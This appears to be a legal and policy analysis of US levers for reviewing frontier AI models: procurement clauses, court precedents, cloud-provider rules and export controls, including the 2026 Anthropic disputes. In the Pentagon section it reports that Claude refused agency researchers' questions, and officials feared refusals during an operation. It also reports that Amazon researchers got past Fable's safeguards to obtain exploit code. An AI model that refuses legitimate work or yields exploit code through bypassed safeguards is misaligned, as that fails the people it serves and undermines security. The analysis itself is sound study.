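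The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, but they can make the change without waiting for permission. To turn this reporting requirement into a review, GSA would need to require notice before the change, a study of dangers beyond the government's own use, and enough time for officials to read the study.

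The clause doesn't cover every developer whose model the government uses, either. Contractors must pass its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data, including those that do so while designing or developing the AI. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, had argued for such a limit, saying that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The limit makes sense if the aim is to protect the data. But if a contractor runs another company's model on its own servers, the developer might never handle government data, and would then have no obligations under the clause.

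A contractor that supplies another company's model is responsible for it despite not controlling it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that the contractor may have to rely on the developer for information about security incidents and changes to the model. A clause meant to require review of dangerous models would have to apply to the developer, no matter who hosts or resells the model.

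GSA can set terms only for its own contracts, so an agency that buys directly from a developer may use different ones. GSA still plans to put the clause through formal rulemaking with public comment, which could change it again.

### How far the Procurement Act goes

The most useful precedent for a president who wants model reviews is President Carter's use of federal contracts to fight inflation. Carter had asked companies to keep pay and price rises below certain limits. The limits were voluntary, but in 1978 he ordered agencies to require companies seeking contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they complied. Trade unions sued, arguing that he had no power to do this.

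The full D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the order and the Procurement Act's goals of economy and efficiency, and found one because slower price rises would probably reduce what the government paid. It accepted that an agency might sometimes have to pass over the lowest bidder, but warned that it was not writing "a blank check for the President to fill in at his will".

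*Kahn* fits AI review well. Carter used government contracts to press companies to follow voluntary pay and price standards, and a president could do the same with voluntary model testing. The court upheld the contract condition even though it covered a company's pay and prices generally, not just its work for the government.

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, stopped President Clinton from going further. In 1995 he issued an executive order barring agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced workers during a lawful strike. The government argued that it was only acting as a customer that wanted reliable suppliers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the court held that the order set labour policy for thousands of companies and conflicted with federal labour law, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. The court didn't decide whether the order was closely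 enough connected to economy and efficiency.

*Reich* is less of a threat to model reviews for now, because no federal statute gives developers a comparable right to release a model. That could change if Congress passed national rules for frontier AI and declared that developers need only follow those rules.

The rulings on COVID-19 vaccines are more worrying for the government. In September 2021 President Biden ordered contractors to follow federal COVID-19 guidance, which required vaccination even for employees who only shared a workplace with people doing contract work. His administration said this would reduce absences and keep projects on schedule.

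Three appeals courts thought President Biden had probably exceeded his authority by requiring federal contractors' workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against him in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), and the Fifth Circuit did so in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), relying on the major questions doctrine. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit made a distinction that matters for AI, holding that the Procurement Act lets a president make the government's purchasing more efficient, but not the companies it buys from.

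The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (April 2023). It found the mandate's connection to economy and efficiency close enough, and held that the major questions doctrine did not apply to the president's own directives. Biden withdrew the mandate the following month, and the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision in December because the case was moot. The government therefore lost its best recent precedent, and the Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

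The courts split again over Biden's minimum wage for federal contractors. The Tenth Circuit (2024) and Fifth Circuit (2025) accepted it as a valid use of the Procurement Act, while a Ninth Circuit panel (2024) rejected it.

Bullock and colleagues are more confident. They describe the usual test as "lenient" and think courts would probably uphold an executive order that put safety conditions in all AI-related federal contracts. They are probably right if the condition covers only the model the government is buying. An agency has an obvious interest in knowing whether a product is insecure or unpredictable, and a study could keep it from buying one that is. Even the Sixth Circuit's narrower reading leaves room for the government to inspect what it buys.

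The proposal to forbid contractors from publishing any advanced model without review is much riskier. The government would be using a purchase to control products it isn't buying, which looks more like the vaccine mandate. *Kahn* still helps, but mainly in the D.C. Circuit, where it is binding. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where a court would follow Ninth Circuit precedent.

A president could try to strengthen the order by declaring that it promotes economy and efficiency, as the law firm Pillsbury notes the 2026 diversity order does. But the declaration would still need a plausible explanation. The government could say that a contractor's unreviewed model might be misused to attack federal computers, which would be very expensive. Models made by companies with no federal contracts could be misused in the same way, so this is an argument for regulating the whole industry.

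### The Pentagon uses its purchasing power

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a $200 million contract the company signed in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that is generally outside the FAR. A FAR clause alone would therefore not have covered one of the government's most important AI deals.

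Officials used this contract to demand fewer safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act. On March 3 he formally excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two statutes.

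One statute addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a sensitive military system. Judge Lin ruled that it did not justify excluding Anthropic. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The D.C. Circuit held in September that this wording can apply to an American company with no hostile intent.

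The court relied on ordinary disagreements between a supplier and a customer. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

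The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the version of Claude already in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still upheld the designation on the grounds that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. By that reasoning, almost any developer could count as a risk if it disagreed seriously enough with the Pentagon about how to use its model. The Pentagon had also skipped procedures that the Act requires before an exclusion, but the judges held that this did not affect the outcome.

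The Pentagon then enforced the exclusion through other companies. It asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, and set itself a deadline of September 30 to end all activities involving those products. A safety review would use much the same methods, with a certificate from each contractor and a duty that extends to suppliers. In this case, the Pentagon used them to exclude Anthropic's products because the company had kept two restrictions.

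National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. This is a problem for model reviews because a civilian agency might study a model and recommend that its developer forbid certain uses. If the Pentagon wanted those uses, it could treat the developer as a supply chain risk for following the recommendation. An executive order creating a review would need to bar agencies from punishing a developer for keeping a safeguard that the review recommended. Even then, it could not override the Act, and a later president could withdraw the order.

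Anthropic has petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the ruling may be overturned. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their decision even though Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic warns in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

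The government opposed the petition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, Judge Lin's injunction blocks the exclusion under the first statute, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out under the second.

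### What a $200 million contract is worth

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. The full amount would equal a little more than one day's sales at that rate, and would average about 0.15 per cent of annualised revenue in each year of the contract.

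The contract mattered more to Anthropic when the company signed it. In August 2025 Anthropic put its annualised revenue at over $5 billion, so $200 million would have been as much as 4 per cent of its revenue. Growth in the company's other business cut the share by more than a factor of ten in a year, which weakened the government's bargaining power.

The contract looks even smaller next to the cost of a delay. Suppose a review made a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue postpone a new model by 90 days. If the model would have added about $810 million a year to revenue, an increase of only 1.25 per cent, the developer would lose $200 million in sales. This comparison is rough, since some customers would buy later and revenue isn't profit. But a company that expected even modest success from its next model would have a good commercial reason to give up the contract.

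Anthropic's decision to keep its two restrictions and accept the loss of the Pentagon's business is consistent with this arithmetic, although its principles may have mattered more than the money. A smaller developer would have less freedom to do the same. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $200 million contract spent in one year would equal 40 per cent of its sales.

The government can also threaten more than the loss of a single contract. Defence contractors buy AI for themselves, and a developer might lose them as customers if they had to avoid its products. Some companies may also value classified work for the experience or the prestige. Officials could exploit this by threatening to exclude a developer from all federal work unless it submitted every model for review. But the broadest threats are also the hardest to defend in court. Judge Lin struck down the ban on contractors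 doing any business with Anthropic, and the vaccine rulings suggest that a broad condition would be vulnerable even without evidence of retaliation.

The government could ask for less and still learn something useful. A $5 million study run alongside a developer's own testing would cost the developer little compared with the value of a $200 million contract, if it didn't delay the public release. Developers often sell agencies the same model they sell other customers, or a modified version of it, so officials would also learn a lot about the commercial product. They could then refuse to buy a model that worried them, but they would need another legal power to keep it off the market.

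## Cloud providers as the point of control

A developer that can afford to lose a federal contract may still rent the computers it uses to train its models. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle know how many chips a customer has booked and for how long, although they usually can't tell what the customer's model will be able to do. As a large buyer of cloud services, the government could make providers report or hold back their other customers' biggest training runs. It could also impose the same duty by regulation, even on providers it doesn't buy from.

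### A clause in federal cloud contracts

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a group of contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Cloud companies that serve civilian agencies normally need an authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that lets many agencies rely on a single assessment of a service's security.

A contract clause could require the provider to notify an agency whenever a customer books more than a certain amount of computing power for training. A stricter version would stop the provider from starting the run until the developer had submitted a study and officials had read it. The booking would trigger the review, so it would happen much earlier than a review triggered by the purchase of a finished model. But with no model to test yet, the study could cover only the training plan, the security of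 the weights and the tests the developer promised to run later.

Under the Procurement Act, such a clause needs a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. The government could argue that its data sits in the same buildings as other customers' work, so it needs to know if any of those customers is training a model that could break into computers. This connection is weak because agencies can insist on separate machines for sensitive work, and a dangerous model could attack federal systems no matter where its developer trained it. A clause limited to training runs that share machines with federal data would be easier to defend, but it would cover hardly any frontier models.

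President Carter's pay and price standards, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in *Kahn*, at least concerned the contractors' own conduct, whereas this clause would control developers that have no contract with the government. A court that followed *Kahn* might uphold a duty to notify, but one that followed the Sixth Circuit's narrower reading probably wouldn't uphold a duty to hold back the run. FedRAMP is an even less promising basis, because it exists to assess services that handle agencies' information.

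Privacy law is another obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving the government a customer's records unless there is legal process, the customer consents or another exception applies. A federal contract isn't an exception, so providers would probably have to write consent into their terms of service. A developer that objected could move to a cloud company with no federal contracts.

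Providers would also be reluctant to risk losing such customers. In 2025 OpenAI alone agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, nearly 28 times the maximum that four companies share under the Pentagon contracts.

### The proposed know-your-customer rule

Regulation would work even if a provider didn't want federal business. On January 19, 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for providers to report foreign customers' training runs as well. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export licensing, combined the two requirements in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule it proposed that January.

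Providers would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses. They would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, including any foreign person who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer or had substantial control over it. They wouldn't have to verify an American customer unless it added a foreign owner to the account or resold some of the service to a foreigner.

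A provider would also have to report to the department if it knew that a deal could let a foreign person train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. It would count as knowing if it was aware of a high probability of this or deliberately avoided the facts. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. The commerce secretary would decide later which models were large enough to count, perhaps by setting a threshold for computing power, and could update the definition as the technology changed.

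The proposal would also have let the department, after an investigation, restrict or ban accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or by customers from a country where such use was common. These powers depended on foreign users' past conduct rather than the risks of a new model. The developer wouldn't have had to write a study or compare alternatives, and officials couldn't have stopped a training run solely because of a report about a dangerous model.

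When the department asked for ideas in 2021, companies had already warned that skilled attackers would get past the identity checks, that compliance would be expensive and that foreign customers might switch to foreign providers. The first objection is more convincing for someone renting a single server to send malicious emails than for a developer that needs thousands of chips for months. A large developer could still use a shell company, but the provider would have more time and more reason to ask who was paying.

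The department doesn't appear to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, including its instruction to require reports on training runs. His own 2021 order is still in effect. In March he extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the order among the measures taken under it. The department could therefore revive the identity checks fairly easily, but it would probably want a new presidential order before requiring the training reports.

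### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

The proposed rule applied mainly to foreign customers because it was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). To use IEEPA, a president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency behind the proposed rule concerns cyberattacks, so a review that also covered biological weapons would probably need a new declaration.

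When the U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Trump's IEEPA tariffs in *Learning Resources*, six justices agreed that raising revenue is different in kind from the powers IEEPA grants. They described those powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. They did not try to define everything the president may do to regulate imports. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding "narrow, but significant".

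The know-your-customer rule would probably survive that reasoning. Verifying a foreign customer's identity and closing its account resemble the ordinary sanctions that the justices contrasted with tariffs. The government would have a weaker case if it charged developers a fee for each training run and kept the money as revenue.

The ruling is less helpful to a president who wants to cover an American developer renting American computers. Such a developer isn't engaged in foreign commerce merely by training a model. The government might argue that the Act covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", and that some leading developers have foreign shareholders. But that argument would bring most large American companies under a law about foreign threats. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would want much clearer words from Congress. The threat must also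 come from abroad. That is plausible if the government fears that foreign spies will steal the model, but not if it fears that the developer will lose control of it.

Bullock and colleagues suggest using IEEPA to make American developers undergo safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad. The foreign sale would supply the foreign interest that the Act requires. The rule would also put pressure on every developer with customers overseas, including those that own their data centres. However, Congress excluded "information" and "informational materials" from the Act, and Bullock and colleagues think it is unclear whether model weights qualify. A developer could also argue that the exclusion covers a service that mostly produces text.

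### Remote access to chips

A foreign company that can't legally buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent access to one, because BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this by a vote of 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as Latham & Watkins noted. It had not become law by June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

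The U.S. *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

A licence requirement lets officials decide whether a foreign customer gets access, so they could ask for a study of the customer's planned model and refuse if the findings worried them. Because "items" in export law include software as well as chips, the bill could also help settle whether a foreign customer's use of a model over the internet needs a licence, which is disputed under current law.

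The bill might even affect some training inside the United States, because its definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad. Read literally, it could cover an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco who starts a training run on chips in Texas. Leading developers employ many foreign researchers, so BIS could put real pressure on them by requiring licences for that access. But the bill's supporters describe it as a way to stop foreign adversaries from renting chips they can't buy. A developer would argue in court that Congress never meant to license domestic AI research. The developer could also avoid the requirement by giving the work to citizens and permanent residents.

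BIS has since restricted some cloud services without the bill. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to certain data centres that serve companies from China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a control on how the data centre will use the chips. Shipping a chip abroad is clearly an export, so BIS didn't need to argue that renting one out is also an export.

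The requirement applies if the supplier knows the data centre will provide those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses for chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train models for the restricted companies. If a data centre won't answer questions about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Suppliers and operators may therefore have to find out about their customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

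That presumption would be useful in a model review because it gives companies a reason to gather information that officials would struggle to collect themselves. But Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the rule as applying to "overseas data centers". If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, no chips are exported, so the November rule apparently doesn't apply. The know-your-customer rule would require the American provider to verify the company and report a large training run, and the Remote Access Security Act could require a licence. If an American developer with no foreign owners rents the same chips, the know-your-customer rule would require only basic account details.

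### Developers that own their computers

The know-your-customer proposal covers computing that a provider offers to a customer, so it doesn't cover a company's use of its own machines. Google, Meta and xAI train their main models largely in data centres they own. Google would have to report on some foreign customers of its cloud business, but not on its own next model. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied much more on rented computing, so extending the rule to American customers would affect them more than their competitors.

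Renting an entire machine wouldn't avoid the proposal, since it expressly includes servers dedicated to one customer. A developer could probably avoid it by leasing a building and filling it with its own chips, because it would then control the hardware. Large developers already have a reason to do this if it saves money, and in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for custom-built data centres. A rule that delayed only runs on rented hardware would give them another reason.

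Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have a conflict of interest, because they make AI models as well as renting out chips. A rival shouldn't have to give one of them a detailed study of its next model just to book a data centre. The provider could report the size and date of the training run, and the developer could send the study directly to the government.

The Defense Production Act's power to collect information doesn't depend on who owns the chips, so it is the most obvious way to learn about a purely domestic run. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar but less familiar power. As Bullock and colleagues explain, it can require companies to supply confidential information for an industry study without accusing them of breaking the law. It could ask both cloud providers and developers with their own data centres about their largest runs, though this power only lets it gather information.

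The commission can also act against "unfair" business practices. It would have to show that a practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. Bullock and colleagues point to earlier settlements in which companies agreed to outside security audits or had to delete models built with illegally collected data. A settlement could require a developer to have its future models reviewed, but the commission would first need a case against that developer. Consumer protection law is also an awkward basis for deciding whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

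Foreign investment can lead to a federal decision even when the developer, its computers and its customers are all American. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews certain investments for risks to national security, and can negotiate conditions or recommend that the president block the deal. One condition might be a review of the developer's models. However, the condition would have to address a risk created by the investment, and a developer could avoid the committee by raising money only from American investors.

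The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president the most drastic power. In a declared emergency, the president may close certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Bullock and colleagues say this definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres used for AI, but they doubt that courts would accept this, and no president has ever used the power. A president who relied on it to demand a study would have to threaten to shut down a data centre.

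## Export licences

A developer that owns its data centres and sells nothing to the government usually still has foreign customers and employees. Export law can require a federal licence before certain technology reaches either group, and officials can refuse the licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this power to finished AI models for the first time, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all users worldwide.

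### How export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS administers it through the Export Administration Regulations, while the State Department controls weapons under a separate system. An item can be a machine, software or "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something else. BIS keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, according to Bullock and colleagues. Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on both the item and its destination. The list already includes one narrow kind of AI software, which trains neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery.

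If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even though nothing has crossed a border. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. So if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to India. A control on model weights would therefore affect a developer's foreign researchers even before the developer sold anything abroad.

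Other rules depend on who will use an item or what they will use it for. BIS's Entity List names companies and other organisations that can't receive specified items without a licence. The "end-use" controls also apply to items that aren't on the control list. An exporter needs a licence even for an ordinary laptop if it knows that the buyer will use it to make a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The exporter can't escape this rule by deliberately avoiding finding out the facts, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

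A developer with millions of users rarely knows that much about any of them. BIS can avoid this problem by sending an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking, and BIS does not publish it. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before issuing broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Nvidia received one about its best AI chips in August 2022, and general rules followed in October.

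### Published software and the rule on model weights

The regulations generally don't apply to software or information that its owner has published, meaning made public with no restrictions on passing it on. Bullock and colleagues conclude that BIS generally can't use them to stop anyone from publishing free and open-source software. The regulations therefore don't cover weights that a developer posts for anyone to download, even if the model is as capable as a private one that needs a licence. Encryption has special rules, which date from the disputes behind *Bernstein* and *Junger*.

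The Biden administration kept this exclusion when it first put model weights on the control list in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the exemption for open-weight models to the difficulty of containing weights once they are public. This difficulty is a good reason not to chase copies of an old model, but a weak argument for letting a developer publish a new one without any review.

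In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, President Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it would have "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule was never formally rescinded, officials could revive the control on model weights by starting to enforce it. Otherwise BIS would have to write a new rule.

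Any new rule with the same exclusion would let developers avoid review by publishing their weights. Few companies that sell access to a model would publish its weights just to avoid applying for a licence. But a company that already planned to publish would face no review, even though it could not recall the weights if they proved dangerous. BIS could narrow the exclusion, which is in its own regulations, but a rule requiring official permission to publish would clearly be open to challenge as a prior restraint.

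CSET suggests dealing with misuse of published models through another part of the regulations, which restricts what Americans do regardless of the item they use. An American who used a freely available model to help someone develop a biological weapon would already be breaking the law. CSET argues that this approach avoids the prior restraint problem because it restricts conduct rather than information. The argument is sound, but the rule applies to the person who misuses the model and doesn't require the developer to study the danger first.

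### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others before the release, and that they spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards.

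Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

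On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

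The letter did not restrict Americans. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic could have applied for licences through BIS's usual online portal, but in practice the restrictions ended through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for these "trusted partners". He did not exempt Fable. He also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

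On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. It still planned to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos to more partners, even though the licence requirement had ended.

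During those 18 days, Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. A published study could have compared the improvement in safety with the burden on users.

Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks in its models, and to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, according to the reporters Frenkel and Swanson's account of Lutnick's letter of June 30. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a publication of a Mexican university, the company also agreed to tell officials promptly about malicious activity.

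Anthropic went further in its own announcement. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test them before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious ways around its safeguards, set aside computing power for government testing, and work with competitors on a voluntary industry standard. The government therefore obtained a commitment to pre-release testing by threatening a private developer's access to foreign customers. But Anthropic did not promise to publish the results or to delay a release if officials disliked them.

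### Whether the law supported the June 12 letter

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and directs the commerce secretary to control "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. It also expressly allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, a description that fits an is-informed letter well.

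However, this power applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process. Congress required that process to include public notice and comment. It also told the agencies to consider how far other countries had developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. These questions roughly correspond to NEPA's alternatives analysis, and the June 12 letter contained no public answers to them.

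In a letter published on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, what authority allowed it to skip the process. BIS's 2018 request for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, which the government could cite, would be weak support for a licence requirement on one company's model, because BIS was then asking how to choose which technologies to control, years before Fable existed.

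The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will use an item or obtain it through someone else. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared such use in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Unlike the first ground, this doesn't depend on identifying a new technology in advance.

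Critics objected that the order's scope did not match that danger. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but Lutnick's letter covered people such as a nurse in Canada or a French engineer in California. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, although it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

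The government's best answer is that an online service is easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a front company in Canada or log in with a stolen account, so a ban limited to a few countries might achieve little. But that reasoning supports identity checks and a ban on resale at least as well as excluding every foreigner. The government's argument would be more convincing if BIS had explained why narrower measures would fail. The House members asked for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it.

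### Is a conversation with a model an export?

Both grounds also depend on whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS published advisory opinions about cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies have relied on them heavily. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to cover such access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

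The strength of the government's case depends on what it says Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. Sending them to a server in Japan would plainly be an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in California would probably be a deemed export. But a customer who types a question never receives the weights, which stay on the developer's or cloud provider's computers. A control on weights alone would have left almost all of Fable's users unaffected while excluding some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

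The government could argue instead that access lets foreigners copy the model through "distillation", in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude releases of object code from the definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a deemed export.

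Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers are themselves technology. A detailed answer on how to build a controlled cyber weapon could be information needed to develop a controlled item, and the developer does send that answer to the user. This theory seems the most promising way to cover dangerous use without waiting for Congress. But it would support requiring a licence only for particular kinds of answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with recipes and tax returns. A developer could also avoid the requirement by reliably blocking those answers, which is what Anthropic and the government were arguing about.

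Harvard Law Review considers the exclusion for published software a plausible defence for Anthropic. The defence is stronger the more broadly the government defines a release, because Anthropic had published only a service, not the program that runs it. If officials insist that access releases the underlying technology, a developer can reply that a product open to the general public has released that technology to everyone. This reply has limits, since Anthropic's terms restrict what customers may do with the model's answers, and Mythos was never open to the public.

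### The government's defence

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter at a House budget hearing in July. He confirmed that the decision had not gone through interagency review and said none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments help review licence applications, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to tell a company that it must apply.

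That answer works reasonably well for section 744.22, which lets BIS inform a company directly. It doesn't fully answer the objection under section 4817, because that section makes the interagency process part of identifying the technology, before any control is imposed. It is also an unattractive rule for a decision of this size, because BIS needed less agreement within the government to stop Anthropic's exports than to let one resume under a licence.

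Kessler said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a complaint by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. He said the technical work was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, CAISI's view of the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, though officials may have had intelligence they could not disclose.

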